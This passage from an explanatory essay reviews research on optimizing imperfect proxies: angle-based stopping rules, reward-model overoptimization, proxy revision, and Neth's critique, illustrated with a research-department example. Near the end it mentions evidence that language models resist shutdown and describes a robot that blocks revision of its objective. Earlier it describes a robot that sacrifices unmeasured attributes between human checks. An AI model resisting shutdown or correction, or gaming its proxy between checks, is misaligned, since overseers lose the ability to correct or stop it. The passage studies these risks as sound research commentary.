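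Karwowski and colleagues also state, in Corollary 1, that the stopping point has the best worst case of any point on the path. This is true in this example if the worst case means the smallest improvement over the start. With the same scale for every candidate, the guaranteed improvement is 8 at (4, 6) and 4 at (0, 10). The claim can fail in a region with more dimensions and more turns, because the first candidate to fall may already have gained a lot while the candidate that has gained least is still rising. The guarantee that no candidate falls before the stopping point still holds in such regions.

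To see how common the decline is, they built small environments such as grid worlds, cliffs that an agent can slip off, random networks of states, and trees. In each one they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. The true value rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The decline was more common and tended to start earlier when the proxy was further from the true reward. It was milder for short-sighted agents, and the number of states made no clear difference. The 19.3% figure is specific to these environments and randomly mixed proxies, so it is not an estimate for proxies that people design or train.

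The stopping rule prevented every decline in true reward, as the theorem guarantees when θ is correct. The table shows the share of true reward that the rule lost.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44% | 42% |
| Grid world with a zero-penalty path | 41% | 37% |
| Grid world | 31% | 22% |
| Tree | 21% | 9% |
| Random network | 10% | 0.1% |

Karwowski and colleagues found these losses somewhat surprising. The loss was smaller when θ was small, and in some runs the rule yielded more reward than optimizing to the end. Four cases in five showed no decline even without the rule, so a rule that guards against every candidate has to give up a lot in runs that would have gone well. They recommend the rule for situations where avoiding a decline is essential.

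The guarantee also depends on θ being a true upper bound on the angle. A designer who believed the angle was at most 15 degrees, when it was 37, would have followed the edge to (0, 10). A bound that is larger than necessary only stops the optimizer too early. In the experiments, the researchers could calculate the angle because they had made both rewards. Elsewhere they suggest estimating it from the method and data that produced the proxy, or from a limited number of expensive expert judgements. The frequencies are also hard to calculate, since the number of corner points of the region grows exponentially with the number of states, and estimates from sample runs are noisy.

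Their appendix extends the rule to revising the proxy. When the rule requires stopping, the designer consults an oracle, which supplies a more accurate proxy and a smaller bound on the angle, and then continues. At (4, 6), the oracle might supply 3a + 2b, which is about 7 degrees from the true objective. The ratio along the edge towards a is now 0.20, which exceeds sin θ at 0.12, so the path continues to (10, 0), where the true value is 20. If the oracle's proxies become arbitrarily accurate, this procedure ends at the true optimum.

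### The value of a fresh proxy

Language-model developers already do a rough version of this when they collect new human judgements during training and fit a new reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their formula to estimate that covering a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each, raises the gold score by β × d × ln k more than a single run does. With the coefficients in the table above, covering a distance of 4 raises the score by 0.61 in a single run and by 2.0 in two rounds.

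Taken literally, the formula implies that k rounds give k times the peak gain of a single round, because each round starts the same curve again. This assumes that each new proxy has the same α and β as the first and that distances add up from round to round. The paper expects the formula to break down when the rounds get short enough, but does not establish how short that is.

### Remedies in the omitted-attribute model

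Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study revising the proxy in the same model they use for their theorem on omitted attributes. They keep the compactness condition and also assume that the true objective is concave and the cost function convex, so extra units of an attribute never become more valuable or require fewer resources as the attributes rise. Their remedies differ in how much they require of the optimizer (the "robot") and of the people using it.

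One remedy is to forbid the robot to change any omitted attribute. The proxy is the true objective with the omitted attributes fixed at their present levels. By Proposition 2, the two then agree at every state the robot may reach, so every gain in the proxy is a real gain. A department that starts at x = y = 3 and may not change significance, y, can raise papers to x = 3.58, for a true value of 6.58 out of a possible 6.64. One that starts at x = 3 and y = 0 reaches only 4.25, because the rule also keeps significance at zero. The paper concedes that it is hard to make a robot leave alone "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes".

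A second remedy lets people watch the robot and, at regular intervals, keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. This doesn't help if the robot may behave in the worst way the model allows. Between two checks, it could raise an included attribute slightly and lower an omitted one enormously. The department might gain a hundredth of a paper and lose all its significance, which would take the true value from 6 to 3.01, and with lower floors the loss could be arbitrarily large. By Proposition 3, the best guaranteed result is no gain, which people get by switching the robot off immediately.

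So they add the assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning it never moves to a state if another feasible state has at least as high a proxy score, keeps every attribute at least as close to its previous value, and keeps at least one strictly closer. An efficient robot may still lower omitted attributes, but only to free resources for the included ones.

With an efficient robot, whether optimization helps depends on which attributes the proxy includes. An attribute's sensitivity is the true value gained per unit of extra resources spent on it. By Theorem 3, if the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any efficient increase in the proxy near the present state also increases the true value, because resources can move only from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more. The proof requires a clear gap between the included and omitted sensitivities,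 and the result is local because sensitivities change with the state.

### One round of revision

Suppose the department has been counting papers and has reached x = 4 and y = 2, for a true value of 6. An hour spent on significance now adds four times as much value as an hour spent on papers, so the department switches its proxy from the paper count to significance. An efficient optimizer moves along the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ = 20.

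| Significance (y) | Papers (x) | True value | Sensitivity of papers | Sensitivity of significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 1.44 | 0.08 |

The new proxy helps until the two sensitivities are equal, and after that it is as bad as the old one. If the department checks after every rise of 0.25 in significance, it overshoots slightly, to y = 3.5 and a true value of 6.62, and then goes back to counting papers. If it checks only after every full unit, it sees an improvement at y = 3, lets the optimizer continue, and loses the whole gain by y = 4. Proposition 4 therefore includes the condition that the robot moves slowly enough that it can't leave the neighbourhood of guaranteed improvement between two checks.

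With more attributes, the procedure can get stuck short of the best state. Suppose the department also cares about teaching, z, the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 20, and the true objective is x + y + z. At x = y = 2 and z = 3.58, the true value is 7.58, while the best possible is 8.21. Papers and significance tie for the highest sensitivity, so if the proxy can include only one attribute, no choice is guaranteed to raise the true value. An optimizer that raises papers might take the hours from significance instead of from teaching.

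Proposition 5 avoids this problem by combining the two remedies. At each check, the proxy covers only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot must hold everything else fixed. In the example, the department first trades teaching for papers with significance fixed, which brings papers and teaching to 3 each and the true value to 8. It then trades papers for significance with teaching fixed, which raises the true value to 8.17, and another round raises it to 8.20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process converges to the best feasible state, but note that it needs the assumptions of both remedies, each of which is hard to implement.

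### What the remedies need people to know

Neth objects that the remedies may require people to measure the attributes they left out because they couldn't measure them. The set of attributes in the proxy changes from one check to the next, so any attribute may have to be included at some point. In the round above, the department replaced the paper count with significance, which it had left out because nobody could count it. Neth asks why the department would need a proxy if it could measure significance well enough to optimize it.

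He adds that calculating a sensitivity requires measuring the true objective, and that holding an attribute constant requires being able to tell whether it has changed. He also repeats his objection that compactness rules out objectives with a lower limit.

The compactness objection is weakest here. Proposition 2 is true by the definition of the proxy, and the proof of Theorem 3 relies only on the behavior of the true objective and the cost near the current state, so neither depends on what happens when attributes fall without limit.

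The objection about sensitivities is partly right. The procedure needs a ranking of the sensitivities, not their exact sizes. A head of department could know that the staff's next hour would be better spent on one careful paper than on a fifth quick one, without having a number for significance. The ranking is easy only when the gap is large, but a wrong ranking does little harm near the best state, where the sensitivities are close. In the example, ranking the attributes wrongly at y = 3.5 for one more step of 0.25 would lower the true value from 6.62 to 6.46.

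The need to measure whatever goes into the proxy can't be avoided in a comparable way, because an optimizer optimizes the proxy continuously. A vague judgement that serves well once a year may be a poor target for a strong optimizer, and an attribute that is audited only occasionally can fall between audits. Neth accepts the broad lesson that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent failure. He thinks using several proxies at once, as some machine-learning researchers do, helps in the same limited way, since the whole set can still miss whatever people can't measure.

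### Stopping when things get worse

Neth offers a weaker rule that he calls chill optimization. People optimize the best proxy they can think of until things start to get worse, then stop, look for a better proxy and begin again. They need to be able to tell whether things are getting better or worse, but they don't need to measure the true value or any sensitivity. Unlike the angle-based rule, this one needs no bound on how wrong the proxy is, but people stop only after a decline has begun.

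The rule limits how far the true value falls, but it may never reach the best state. It may not even improve on the starting point, since the true value can fall from the first step. Neth finds the rule plausible for public policy, although officials may have legal or institutional reasons to keep using a target that has stopped working.

Stopping at the first sign of harm fails if the harm shows up late. The department that started at x = y = 3 went through true values of 6, 6.58, 6, 5.17 and 4.25 as it counted papers. If it sees each value at once, it notices the drop from 6.58 to 6 and stops at 6, the value it started with. If it sees each value one stage late, it stops at 5.17. If it sees each value two stages late, the count has already reached its maximum and the true value is 4.25. Long delays are realistic because a paper's significance can take years to become clear.

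People also have to know why things are getting worse. If a department's research suffers because a rival has hired away its best staff, dropping a useful measure in response would add to the damage. The reverse mistake, keeping a harmful measure, is harder to notice, because a large new grant could keep research improving for years even while the push for more papers harms it. Neth points out that outside events can also change conditions so that a proxy that used to work no longer does.

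With AI systems, stopping means switching the system off or changing its objective, and the system may prevent this. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it isn't clear how much of this is role-play. He still considers preventing such resistance easier than constructing the right proxy for every state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive remedies also depend on the system allowing changes, because a robot that blocks the next revision keeps optimizing the last proxy. In the round of revision above, it would pass 6.64 and end at 4.25, as low as when the department counted only papers.
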